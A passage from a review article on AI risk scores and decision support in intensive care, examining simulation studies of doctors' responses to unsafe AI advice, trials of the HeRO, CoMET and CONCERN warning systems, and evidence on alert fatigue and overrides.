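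Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, which is useful only if the AI is reliable. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a later study with some of the same authors, notes that early models for recommending sepsis treatment drew criticism for recommending too little treatment for the sickest patients. A persuasive explanation of such a model's advice could do harm by leading clinicians to follow it.

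### Recognising unsafe advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), researchers at Imperial College London tested how 19 ICU doctors responded to unsafe AI advice in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the bedside nurse. The doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined each patient, read the data and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw an AI recommendation with an explanation and could change their prescription. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe. In an earlier trial of the cases with other doctors, 93% of ratings matched the intended label of safe or unsafe.

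Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they evidently noticed something odd. But they did not look noticeably more at any of the four kinds of explanation when the advice was unsafe, although one would expect them to if explanations help people find the flaw in bad advice. Gaze is an imperfect measure, because a doctor may understand a short explanation at a glance, but the result provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

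*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports on 38 doctors in the same kind of simulation. Most rejected the unsafe advice, and many asked for a senior colleague, but some accepted the advice. The experimenter playing the nurse influenced a few doctors to accept it, so a second person at the bedside is not always a safeguard.

The doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because some people will revise a dose when asked for it a second time. The initial doses varied widely even though every doctor had the same information. The study found no significant correlation between how unusual a doctor's doses were and how easily the doctor was misled, so a hospital could not use prescribing habits to identify who needs protection from bad advice.

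Unsafe advice was probably easier to catch because the doctors had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and could compare the recommendation with their own. Software that shows its recommendation first removes that check. Several doctors in later experiments also preferred to form their own view before seeing the software's output.

Güzey and colleagues hoped that explanations would make AI advice contestable. The doctors did contest unsafe advice, but apparently by comparing it with their own judgement. This works when an experienced intensivist would recognise a dose as dangerous. It is less likely to work when the doctor has no firm view, for example on whether a preterm infant is infected, and an explanation could help most in these cases.

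### When the model's reasons lower trust

In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of a tool that predicts bacteraemia, an infection of the bloodstream. They recruited 47 critical care doctors from five Israeli hospitals and assigned each to one version. Each doctor read three cases, explored the screen, asked for the prediction and said whether they agreed with it.

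In one version, a table listed the ten features that most influenced the algorithm's prediction, many of which doctors do not normally use. In another, the table showed the current values that doctors usually check. The third version used the same values as the second, but doctors had to type them in before they could see the rest. All three versions also included charts of ten measurements over time.

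Doctors' agreement with the predictions did not differ between the versions. In a questionnaire afterwards, doctors who had seen the algorithm's own features reported less trust in the tool. This effect was borderline significant (p = 0.05) in a study that tested many relationships, so it needs to be replicated. The three groups had only 15 or 16 doctors each, and each doctor made three decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in agreement.

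If the effect is real, doctors trusted the version that showed what the model had used less than the one that showed familiar values. The familiar values described the patient but gave little information about how the model had reached its prediction. Clinicians in interviews had also preferred reasons that matched their own thinking. A designer could therefore raise trust by showing doctors what they expect to see, without making it any easier to tell when the model is wrong.

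The experiment cannot show whether either table would help with that, because every prediction was correct. In a real unit, lower trust would be a drawback when the prediction is right and an advantage when it is wrong.

Typing in the values did not clearly increase trust. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have found it dull or redundant. Decision support is also supposed to remove this kind of work.

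There is little evidence on how much time explanations take. Katzburg and colleagues set no time limit and compared the versions by agreement and trust, while the eye-tracking study measured attention during a single decision. Even an explanation that took only 30 seconds to read would use up half of the minute per patient that the early version of AWARE saved.

### Scores and similar patients

None of the experiments described here compared a single score or a similar-case view with the full data. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* comes closest. In it, 25 ICU fellows (doctors in specialist training) planned treatment for four real patients with complicated sepsis. The fellows had the patient's record in every case and an AI display in three of the four. They thought aloud, so the researchers could see when a piece of information changed their reasoning.

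For every display, a model trained on about 15,000 ICU patients found the 100 past patients most like the current one, and the software summarised them. Two displays gave a single risk figure, either for needing a vasopressor 12 hours later or for dying in hospital. Others showed what doctors had done for the similar patients, how risk differed between treatments, which of the patient's features were unusual, or a recommended treatment. The fellows never saw the similar patients individually, so the study did not test a plot like the one for preterm infants.

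Some of the summaries had visible effects:

| Patient | What the display showed | What the fellows did |
|---|---|---|
| Man in his 70s, third day in the ICU | Diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) as an option | 12 of 19 considered them, compared with 1 of 6 without AI |
| The same man | A recommendation to wean him off the second vasopressor | All 6 who saw it accepted it |
| Woman in her 60s, first day | Past heart valve disease as an unusual feature | 4 of 5 looked for more evidence about her heart and decided she could tolerate more fluid |
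| Woman in her 80s, first day | Most doctors had not given similar patients a vasopressor | All who saw it gave fluid |

The displays could influence treatment just by mentioning diuretics, without recommending them. Nine of the 12 fellows who considered diuretics went on to give them. Choosing which options to list can steer a decision, as the Bristol doctor had feared. But the comparison group had only six fellows, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

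The study also can't show whether any of these changes in plan were improvements. The man's own doctors had not given diuretics. The doctors of the woman in her 80s had removed fluid, the opposite of what the fellows did after seeing that most doctors had avoided vasopressors. Neither fact shows that the fellows were wrong, because nobody knows how the patients would have done on another treatment.

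The single risk figures mostly affected fellows' confidence and what they did next. A middling risk encouraged some fellows to gather information, for example by giving a small amount of fluid and watching the response. One fellow felt more confident about trying fluid first after seeing a prediction that the patient would not need a vasopressor. Fellows disagreed about which risk was worth predicting. One thought mortality was the right outcome to predict, while another was more concerned with how to get patients off vasopressors.

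Unusual features had an observed influence, but the list of features that the patient shared with similar patients did not. This fits the claim that clinicians value novelty. The valve disease was a false lead, though, because the woman's latest heart scan showed no current disease. Checking it took extra time but left the fellows more willing to give fluid. None of the six who reviewed her without AI gave more than a litre.

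The fellows readily rejected some of the advice. In the displays, giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor appeared to have the best results for two patients with low blood pressure, and many fellows disagreed. One fellow argued that a patient's kidneys were failing because of liver disease and that she needed a higher blood pressure. The displays may also have been misleading, since the similar patients who went untreated may have been less ill to begin with.

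Several other fellows were surprised by a recommended plan, but came up with new justifications for it and then followed it. This could be good clinical thinking, since surprising advice may point to something a doctor has missed. But intelligent people can usually find reasons for a wrong answer too, and the study had no agreed set of right answers to show which had happened.

One fellow chose diuretics because they seemed to have the better outcome in "data from 100 patients". The risk for each treatment came only from the patients among those 100 who had received it, and there could be as few as ten, so the estimate was much less certain than the fellow thought. A display that reports a risk for each treatment needs to show how many patients each estimate is based on, even though this adds another number to read.

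A direct test of the two designs would not be hard to set up. Researchers could select patients whose diagnosis later became certain and give ICU clinicians the record alone, the record with a score, or the record with a similar-case view. Some of the scores would have to be wrong, so that the experiment could measure how often clinicians rejected wrong scores and correct ones, along with time and workload. This would take more work than asking clinicians whether they like a plot, but it would answer the question that Güzey and colleagues left open.

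### Conditions that simulation leaves out

Herasevich and colleagues tested their viewer on off-duty clinicians in two quiet offices. The 35-minute test of ClinicalVis would have included about 12 disruptions at the rate Held and colleagues observed on real rounds. A simple display might be even more useful with that many disruptions, because a doctor who loses her place could find it again quickly. An explanation with several parts might be less useful, because she would have to start reading again.

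Most of the experiments also present one patient at a time. A doctor with 20 patients has to decide whether to read an explanation for one of them or spend that time on another. In a simulation, reading the explanation only delays the end of the session, so clinicians probably read more of it than they would at work.

Experiments may also leave out the patient. Seven of the 14 ClinicalVis participants said that not seeing the patient considerably reduced their confidence, and one estimated that 90% of the signals come from looking at the patient. The mannequins in the Imperial College simulations only partly solve this problem. Without a real patient, clinicians may rely more on software than they would at the bedside.

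Few of the experiments continue past the first decision. Intensivists often give a small dose and watch what happens because, as one clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". A doctor who follows doubtful advice about fluid on a real unit may discover the mistake within half an hour and correct it, but a simulation that ends with the prescription counts that doctor as having accepted bad advice.

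Repeated use could change the results in either direction. In the 2011 experiment, the median time with the new display fell from 93 seconds for the first patient to 60 for the second, so a test of a few minutes can underestimate a display that people will use for years. Trust may also change. A doctor who sees unsafe advice several times in one session has good reason to stay alert, but might stop looking for it if it appeared only once in a few hundred recommendations.

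The volunteers are unlikely to be typical either. Herasevich and colleagues invited 165 clinicians, and 20 took part. Scheduling probably explains much of the low turnout, since participants had to come in pairs, but clinicians with no interest in new displays are also the least likely to volunteer their free time.

*A Novel Continuous Real-Time Vital Signs Viewer for Intensive Care Units* (2024) tested a tablet display during real rounds. ICU attending physicians assessed each patient as usual, made a plan and completed a questionnaire before they saw the patient's vital signs in the new viewer. This order suits a test of whether the viewer shows doctors anything new, because anything that changes the plan must be something they had not already known or noticed. But it cannot measure whether the viewer saves time, since the doctors have already done the work that it might replace.

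## Hospital trials of risk scores and decision support

Simulated cases end when the clinician chooses a treatment, so they cannot show whether patients do better. In a hospital trial, staff use the software at work and researchers measure patient outcomes. A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the display. Before-and-after studies compare outcomes in the same unit before and after the software is introduced, so anything else that changed between the two periods can also produce a difference.

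### HeRO, one number for preterm infants

HeRO is one of the best-tested single metrics in intensive care. It uses heartbeat data from the bedside monitor to estimate a preterm infant's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours. The calculation combines the standard deviation, sample asymmetry and sample entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of the intervals between heartbeats. The screen shows the result as a multiple of the average risk, with a graph of the past five days.

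*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomised trial of 3,003 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, conducted in nine American NICUs between 2004 and 2010. The monitor calculated a score for every infant but displayed it for only half. Staff learned to examine the infant and consider blood tests when the score rose, but the protocol did not require any action.

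The primary outcome was the number of days, out of 120, that an infant was alive and off the ventilator. It averaged 95.9 days with the display and 93.6 without, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.08). The 2.3-day difference was larger than the two days that Moorman and colleagues had planned to detect, but it was not significant because outcomes varied so much between infants. With 3,000 infants, the intended 90% chance of detecting a two-day difference required a standard deviation of about 17 days. The actual standard deviation was about 36 days, which reduced the chance to about one in three.

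Mortality was one of four secondary outcomes. With the display, 122 of 1,500 infants died (8.1%), compared with 152 of 1,489 without it (10.2%), or one fewer death for every 48 infants monitored. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.99). The average infant stayed in the trial for 61 days, so staff would have the score on screen for about 2,900 infant-days per death prevented. That is worthwhile if each check takes only a glance.

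The result is fragile, though, because one more death in the display group would have raised P above 0.05 in a simple comparison of the two percentages. It still deserves more weight than most borderline findings because death is easy to measure and no centre had higher mortality with the display. A second trial would be valuable, but none of similar size seems to have taken place.

Infants who weighed less than 1,000 grams accounted for 85% of the deaths. In this group, mortality was 13.2% with the display and 17.6% without it. The test for a difference in effect between the two weight groups was not significant (P = 0.22), so the results do not establish that HeRO helps only the smallest infants.

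### Sepsis deaths, blood tests and false alarms

The deaths fit the pattern expected if the display led to earlier treatment. Proven sepsis was about equally common in the two groups, at 358 cases with the display and 379 without. But 36 infants with sepsis died within 30 days in the display group, compared with 61 in the other group. That difference of 25 deaths makes up most of the overall difference of 30.

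Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013), in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, examined the same infants in more detail. Mortality within 30 days of a bloodstream infection was 11.8% with the display and 19.6% without. When staff could see the index, it also had fewer large, abrupt jumps in the days before diagnosis, possibly because they were catching infections earlier.

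This analysis does not confirm the trial independently, and it compares groups that formed after randomisation. If the display had prompted staff to test more and find milder infections, septic infants in that group would have looked healthier even if nobody had benefited. The numbers of proven cases were similar, so this probably explains little of the difference.

The display led to slightly more testing. Infants whose score was visible had 1.8 blood cultures a month for suspected sepsis, compared with 1.6 for the rest (P = 0.05). They spent 15.7 days on antibiotics, compared with 15.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Moorman (2022) concedes in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* that most high scores are false alarms because sepsis is rare, but suggests that low scores reassured staff often enough to cancel out most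 of the extra testing.

A nurse could misread a score of 4, which means four times the average risk, as a sign that an infant probably has sepsis. The average risk of proven sepsis in the trial was only 0.62% per 24 hours, so an infant with that score had about a 2.5% chance of developing it in the next day.

Critics worry that heart rate variability monitoring will lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, cite an earlier study in which monitored infants received three more days of antibiotics on average. They also cite a cohort of 2,384 infants in which more than 90% of raised scores were unrelated to sepsis.

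A NICU in Rotterdam added a step between the risk score and the antibiotics. When an infant's score rises by more than 2 points, clinicians can order blood tests for inflammation, which usually come back within 90 minutes. If those tests are abnormal, they take a culture and start antibiotics. Infants who already look septic get antibiotics at once.

Kurul and colleagues compared 515 infants admitted before the change with 620 admitted afterwards. Deaths within ten days of a blood culture fell from 39 in 377 episodes to 34 in 434, but the difference was not statistically significant. Infants with sepsis had less organ failure, and antibiotic use did not rise. The typical infant had three blood tests for inflammation instead of one, a real burden for a baby who weighs a kilogram. The unit also began using a new drug for suspected sepsis in 2020, and adjusting for changes in treatment slightly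 reduced the apparent benefit.

Moorman lists fewer neurodevelopmental problems among HeRO's lasting benefits, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among the trial's infants of 1,000 grams or less, 39.4% of those with the display died or had serious impairment by 18 to 22 months, compared with 44.4% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial's commercial ties are another reason to repeat it. HeRO's manufacturer supplied the equipment and data-collection software, and two of the investigators, including Moorman, owned shares in the company. An independent statistician analysed the results.

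### CoMET, two risks and a ranking

The University of Virginia group behind HeRO later helped develop CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) for older patients. It plots each patient's cardiovascular risk on the horizontal axis and respiratory risk on the vertical axis, both as multiples of the unit's average risk. The patient appears as a comet with the bed number in its head and a tail that traces the past three hours. A long tail to the lower left of the head means that both risks have risen quickly.

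Spaeder, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, describe the version for a children's unit. Beside the plot, the screen ranks all patients by

√(*c*² + *r*²),

where *c* is the cardiovascular score and *r* is the respiratory score. This is the straight-line distance from the corner of the plot where both risks are zero. In their unit, a doctor or an advanced practice provider (a senior nurse or physician assistant who can treat patients) must evaluate any child who has a score above 4 or a score that has risen by 2 in three hours.

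A few invented patients show what the ranking leaves out:

| Cardiovascular score | Respiratory score | Ranking score | Is either score above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.0 | No |
| 4.9 | 1 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | No |
| 4.1 | 1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | No |

The first two children are tied, but the first has a raised risk of both problems, while the second's risk is almost entirely circulatory. Staff might prepare to intubate the first and look for an infection in the second. If neither score had risen recently, only the second child would trigger an evaluation. The third child ranks slightly above the fourth (4.24 compared with 4.22), although the protocol calls for a doctor only for the fourth.

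The ranking score is also harder to interpret than its parts. Each part is a multiple of the average risk, but the score is not, since a child with average risks gets 1.4. The score also gives equal weight to a doubling of either risk, even if one of the two events is much more common in the unit. The ranking is useful for deciding whom to look at first, and the plot beside it shows most of what the ranking leaves out.

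### CoMET in intensive care

*Impact of predictive analytics based on continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (2018) was the first study of the display in adult intensive care. Researchers put CoMET on a large monitor in a surgical and trauma ICU and used the same hospital's medical ICU, which did not have the display, as a control. They compared 4,275 patient records from the seven months before installation and the seven months after. Septic shock fell by half in the surgical unit and by 10% in the medical unit. Emergency intubation, haemorrhage and death did not change significantly.

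*Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* reports the halving as a drop from 34 patients to 17, and advises caution because retrospective before-and-after studies are prone to several kinds of bias. A control unit helps because a hospital-wide change should affect both units. But surgical and medical patients develop sepsis for different reasons, so a change in surgical practice could lower the rate in one unit alone. Also, a significant fall in one unit and a non-significant fall in the other do not prove that the two changes differed.

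Spaeder and colleagues studied CoMET in a 24-bed pediatric intensive care unit, with no control unit. They compared 18 months before its introduction with 18 months after, leaving out the three months in between. They counted cardiac arrests, although the models behind the scores predict sepsis and emergency intubation.

| | Before CoMET | After CoMET |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-days | 8,658 | 10,409 |
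| Cardiac arrests | 26 | 25 |
| Arrests per 1,000 patient-days | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arrests per 1,000 patient-days in which the heartbeat did not return | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Arrests fell, but not significantly. Arrests without return of the heartbeat did fall significantly (P = 0.01), though the rates correspond to only about 12 events before CoMET and 4 after. Spaeder and colleagues suggest that staff who had seen a high score were better prepared, for example when intubating a child whose heart might stop during the procedure. Staff restored the heartbeat in 88% of arrests linked to intubation after CoMET, up from 50% before.

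*Predictive analytics characterize cardiovascular function and outcomes following cardiac surgery* reports that CoMET scores rose in the 12 hours before cardiac arrest, so the display may well have given staff some warning. More children had their heartbeat restored after an arrest, but the study does not show that more of them survived to leave the unit. The share of cases that ended in death in the PICU did not change.

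Spaeder and colleagues also did not adjust for age or illness and could not measure how often staff followed the response protocol. They report that at least one score was above 4 for 4.7% of the time, or 21 instances a day. With about 19 children in the unit, 4.7% of their hourly scores would be about 21 a day, so the instances are probably hourly scores rather than separate patients. A child who stayed above 4 for seven hours would account for a third of them. The protocol could therefore have required far fewer than 21 evaluations a day, but nobody counted them.

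### A randomised trial on a cardiology ward

Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested CoMET outside the ICU, on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward. The trial covered 10,422 inpatient visits. Ward nurses look after more patients than ICU nurses and check each one less often, so they are more likely to learn something new from a warning. They also have fewer treatments available, and the next step is often a transfer to intensive care.

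Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) published the trial's protocol in advance as *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*. The protocol divided the ward into 14 clusters of about four rooms each. Every two months, a new random draw decided which clusters would have the display. If a patient's score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guideline suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner. In earlier data, such rises had occurred two or three times per ward per day, or about once every three shifts for each nurse. Research coordinators joined ward rounds to show the display and answer questions about it.

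The display made no significant difference to the primary outcome, hours free of clinical deterioration in the 21 days after admission. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, an emergency transfer to the ICU, emergency intubation or emergency surgery. Among patients who deteriorated, those whose beds had the display had more event-free hours, but the difference could have been due to chance.

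The outcome was not very sensitive because patients who went home without an event counted as having the full 504 hours. If 5% of patients deteriorated, the other 95% would have the maximum regardless of the display. Delaying every deterioration by a day would raise the average by only 1.2 hours. If the typical event came at around 100 hours, preventing one in five events would add about four hours to an average of 484.

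Staff also disturbed the randomisation. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and that sicker patients tended to move to those beds. The protocol had allowed for losing 11% of patients to transfers and room changes, but it assumed that the display would not influence where patients went.

These moves could have hidden a benefit. The analysis stopped following patients when they changed beds and recorded no deterioration for them. If a patient who was getting worse in an ordinary bed moved to a display bed and then had a cardiac arrest, the arrest would not count against the ordinary bed, so ordinary beds would look safer than they were. The size of this bias is unknown, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large effect of the display than against any effect. The moves are also a sign that staff valued the display,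 or at least wanted their sickest patients to have it.

Patients with a large spike in their score stayed in hospital twice as long on average as other patients (6.8 days compared with 3.4). The score may therefore have identified sicker patients without improving their care. But patients who stay longer also have more time to have a spike, so the comparison may overstate how informative the score is.

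### CONCERN, a warning built on nurses' charting

CONCERN predicts deterioration in the next 24 hours from records of what nurses do. A worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require and writes extra notes, perhaps because the patient has become paler or takes longer to recover after being turned. These patterns are in the record, but doctors rarely notice them. The model displays its prediction as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated every hour, and staff can click on it to see the reasons.

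Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in four American hospitals for a year each. They randomised 74 units (53 ordinary wards and 21 ICUs), half of which had the icon. The icon did not interrupt anyone or require a response, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

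The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays:

| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to the ICU | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The reported 11.2% reduction in length of stay looks like a mistake, because both the ratio and the average hours give 8.6%.

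If staff moved patients to the ICU earlier, that would explain both the additional transfers and the fewer deaths. At usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have made about 447 unplanned transfers. They made about 58 more than that and had about 133 fewer deaths than expected. The extra transfers take up scarce ICU beds, but if these estimates are right, the reduction in deaths easily justifies them.

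The effect may be smaller than it appears, partly because the analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. A patient who went to the ICU unexpectedly and died there would count as a transfer. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients had died, they would not fully account for the 133 fewer deaths, but a count of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any other outcome. A red icon could prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient. That may be good care, but the resulting exclusion would lower the CONCERN group's death count without saving a life. Rossetti and colleagues do not report how many patients were excluded this way.

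The confidence intervals look too narrow for a trial that randomised units. For an uncommon event, the standard error of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is roughly

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of events in the two groups. This formula assumes that patients are independent. With 181 and 265 deaths it gives 0.096, and hence an interval from 0.533 to 0.778, which is almost exactly the published one. The same happens for sepsis and ICU transfers. Patients in one unit share staff and habits, so a cluster trial normally has wider intervals. Rossetti and colleagues write that all their analyses accounted for clustering, but the adjustment seems to have made almost no difference. If mortality differed among the units for reasons unrelated to CONCERN, the true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests.

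These doubts concern the size of the effect more than its direction. The result is still hard to apply to intensive care because the main analysis pools ICUs with wards. ICU patients cannot benefit from an earlier transfer to the ICU, and their nurses already check them at least hourly. The usual-care group also had 12 of the 21 ICUs, and more patients die in ICUs than on wards. The researchers adjusted for time spent in an ICU, which should remove most of that imbalance.

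### Why the results differ

A natural explanation is that a display works only if somebody has to respond to it. The studies do not support this very well:

| System and setting | Design | Response to a high or rising score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeRO, nine NICUs | Randomised by infant | Examination advised | Fewer deaths, primary outcome not significant |
| HeRO, Rotterdam NICU | Before and after | Blood tests suggested, antibiotics if abnormal | Less severe sepsis, deaths not significantly lower |
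| CoMET, Virginia PICU | Before and after | Evaluation required | Arrests not significantly lower, fewer without return of heartbeat |
| CoMET, cardiology ward | Randomised by room | Nurse assessment suggested | No improvement |
| CONCERN, wards and ICUs | Randomised by unit | None specified | Fewer deaths, more ICU transfers |

None of the three randomised trials required clinicians to respond, yet two reported fewer deaths. HeRO and the ward version of CoMET came with almost the same advice, and in the ward trial coordinators also went on rounds. A required response therefore cannot explain why the HeRO trial succeeded and the ward trial did not.

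Only the PICU study had a mandatory response. Comparing it with the ward trial gives little evidence of whether the requirement mattered, because the two differ in patients' ages, illnesses, staffing, outcomes and study design. The PICU staff may also have ignored the protocol much of the time. A fair test would use the same display in similar units and randomise only whether a response is mandatory.

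Alerting the people whose job is to respond may not be enough either. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports on 571 patients in eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Software sent alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for the others. In the first group, 17.8% of patients were transferred to the ICU, compared with 18.2% in the second. The trial was small and took place on wards outside the ICU, and an ICU transfer can be a good or bad result.

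*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports fewer cardiac arrests among patients whose alerts got a response, but the comparison is badly confounded. Among 2,906 ward admissions with an alert, cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the rest. Clinicians chose which patients to reassess or treat. In addition, a patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted in the group without a response, so responding would look protective even if it had no effect.

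The illness being predicted probably matters more. HeRO screens for one main illness in a fairly uniform group of patients, about one in ten of whom die, and staff can start antibiotics within the hour. A CoMET score on a cardiology ward can rise because of infection, bleeding, heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and the nurse has to work out which before anyone can treat it. This fits the formal argument that predicting a bad outcome is a poor guide to treatment when the outcome has many causes.

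HeRO is also more likely to give staff new information. According to Moorman, many of the heart rate dips it detects are too small to set off an alarm, and nobody can see the pattern by glancing at the monitor. CONCERN's icon informs the bedside nurse and the doctor at the same time. The nurse already suspects that something is wrong, but the doctor may not, so the information may be new only to the doctor.

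CONCERN deliberately measures what clinicians think. If its effect on mortality is confirmed, a model can help patients by alerting other clinicians to a nurse's concern, even if it detects the illness no earlier than the nurse did. This would weaken Moorman's argument that hospital records mostly reflect what clinicians already think, so models using continuous heart and breathing signals will always be better than those without them.

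CONCERN and the ward trial of CoMET may have had different results partly because they used different outcomes. Emergency transfers to the ICU rose in the CONCERN units while deaths fell. The CoMET trial counted these transfers as deterioration, so its display could have looked useless or harmful if it led staff to move patients sooner. But the CoMET trial also compared mortality at 21 days and found no improvement, which makes it less likely that the choice of outcome hid a large benefit.

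The simplicity of the display might also matter. HeRO shows one number and CONCERN shows one colour, while CoMET shows two risks and a tail. The two systems with simpler displays had better results, but the three systems also differ in data, patients and purpose. No trial has compared a simple and a detailed display of the same model.

These studies counted blood cultures, antibiotics and ICU transfers, all of which create work, but none reports how long staff spent looking at the scores or how much mental effort it took to interpret them. One cluster trial of decision support for delirium measures ICU nurses' cognitive load, but no results seem to have appeared as of December 2026.

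## Daily use: which tools clinicians keep using and which they ignore

Trials provide training sessions and coordinators. Once a trial ends, staff decide for themselves how much attention to give a tool that is already on their screens. Hospitals can track this by logging dismissed alerts and opened pages, or by asking staff.

Wong, Berenbrok and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitators and Barriers to Interacting With Clinical Decision Support in the ICU*, surveyed doctors and pharmacists in several countries and followed up with interviews. Of the 48 survey respondents, 75% thought responding to alerts was part of their job, but 56.5% felt they had alert fatigue. In the interviews, clinicians found it easier to respond well when an alert concerned patient safety, was specific, had a clear priority and took little effort to answer. Feedback also helped. The barriers were the number of alerts,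 irrelevant content, responses that were hard to enter and the working environment.

Wong and colleagues recommend tailoring the software to the ICU. A drug interaction that would be dangerous at home may matter less in a unit where staff already monitor heart rhythm and test blood every few hours. Only about 15.5% of those invited answered the survey, so its 56.5% figure is a poor estimate of how common alert fatigue is among ICU staff.

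### What an override means

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on, usually by placing the order that triggered it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Evaluators judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. The studies were not specific to intensive care. Because the share of appropriate overrides varied so widely, a high override rate could mean careless clinicians or poor software.

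Logs from two Saudi hospitals suggest that the software is a reason clinicians ignore alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients, so a doctor ordering ten drugs for a new patient would see about 32. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts. For 37.7%, the log contained no reason, so it can't show whether the doctor considered the alert or dismissed it without reading it.

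*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports a review of patients' records for 382 alerts about 20 drugs, which found only 28 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably more relevant. Overriding all 382 alerts would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed 28 real problems.

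Doctors seem to take more care with sicker patients. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* analysed 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. This is mildly encouraging for ICUs, although doctors still overrode most alerts for the sickest patients.

Repeated reminders seem to reduce clinicians' acceptance more than a heavy patient load does. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during a patient encounter. If that fall compounded, a clinician who accepted half of the reminders that came alone would accept about 17% when four came together. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose, but the number of patients a clinician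 saw made no difference. The patients who triggered the most reminders also had the most complicated problems, which could explain part of the fall.

A lack of alert fatigue can be a sign of poor alerts. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

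### A useful display that residents ignored

The AWARE display roughly halved the time doctors needed to find facts in a laboratory test, but few clinicians on a working unit used it to acknowledge alerts. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* reports a test of whether ICU clinicians would acknowledge a severe sepsis alert faster in the electronic record than by text page. Too few acknowledged alerts in the new system for the researchers to answer the question.

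To find out why, the researchers held a discussion over a pizza lunch. Only the four clinicians who had written comments on the survey came. They blamed alert fatigue, interruptions, human error and information overload, and discussed the residents' particular lack of interest in AWARE. These four were keen on the project, so they may not have known what discouraged the others.

Residents work in the unit on required rotations, so they may leave before a second screen has helped them enough to justify the effort of learning it. Permanent staff have years to benefit. An experiment that measures speed on the fourth patient does not capture this difference.

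### Six principles from installing CoMET

CoMET, which improved no outcomes in its randomised trial on a cardiology ward, has nevertheless stayed in use for years. *Principles for Real-World Implementation of Bedside Predictive Analytics Monitoring* (2021) describes its installation during 2020 in five ICUs and nine other settings at two American hospitals. The installers held more than 100 sessions with staff and drew six principles from them:

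| Principle | What worried staff | What the hospitals did |
|---|---|---|
| Make the science understandable | They could already see the vital signs and look up the blood results | Went through the published evidence and the scores of current patients |
| Disturb the workflow as little as possible | Extra work during the COVID-19 pandemic | Put the scores on wall monitors and, at one hospital, beside the vital signs in the record |
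| Involve staff at every level | Nurses expected doctors to be unreceptive to calls about a raised score | Trained both groups together where possible |
| Fit the training to the role and the hospital | The software had predicted events that never happened | Taught the score as a sign of instability as well as a prediction |
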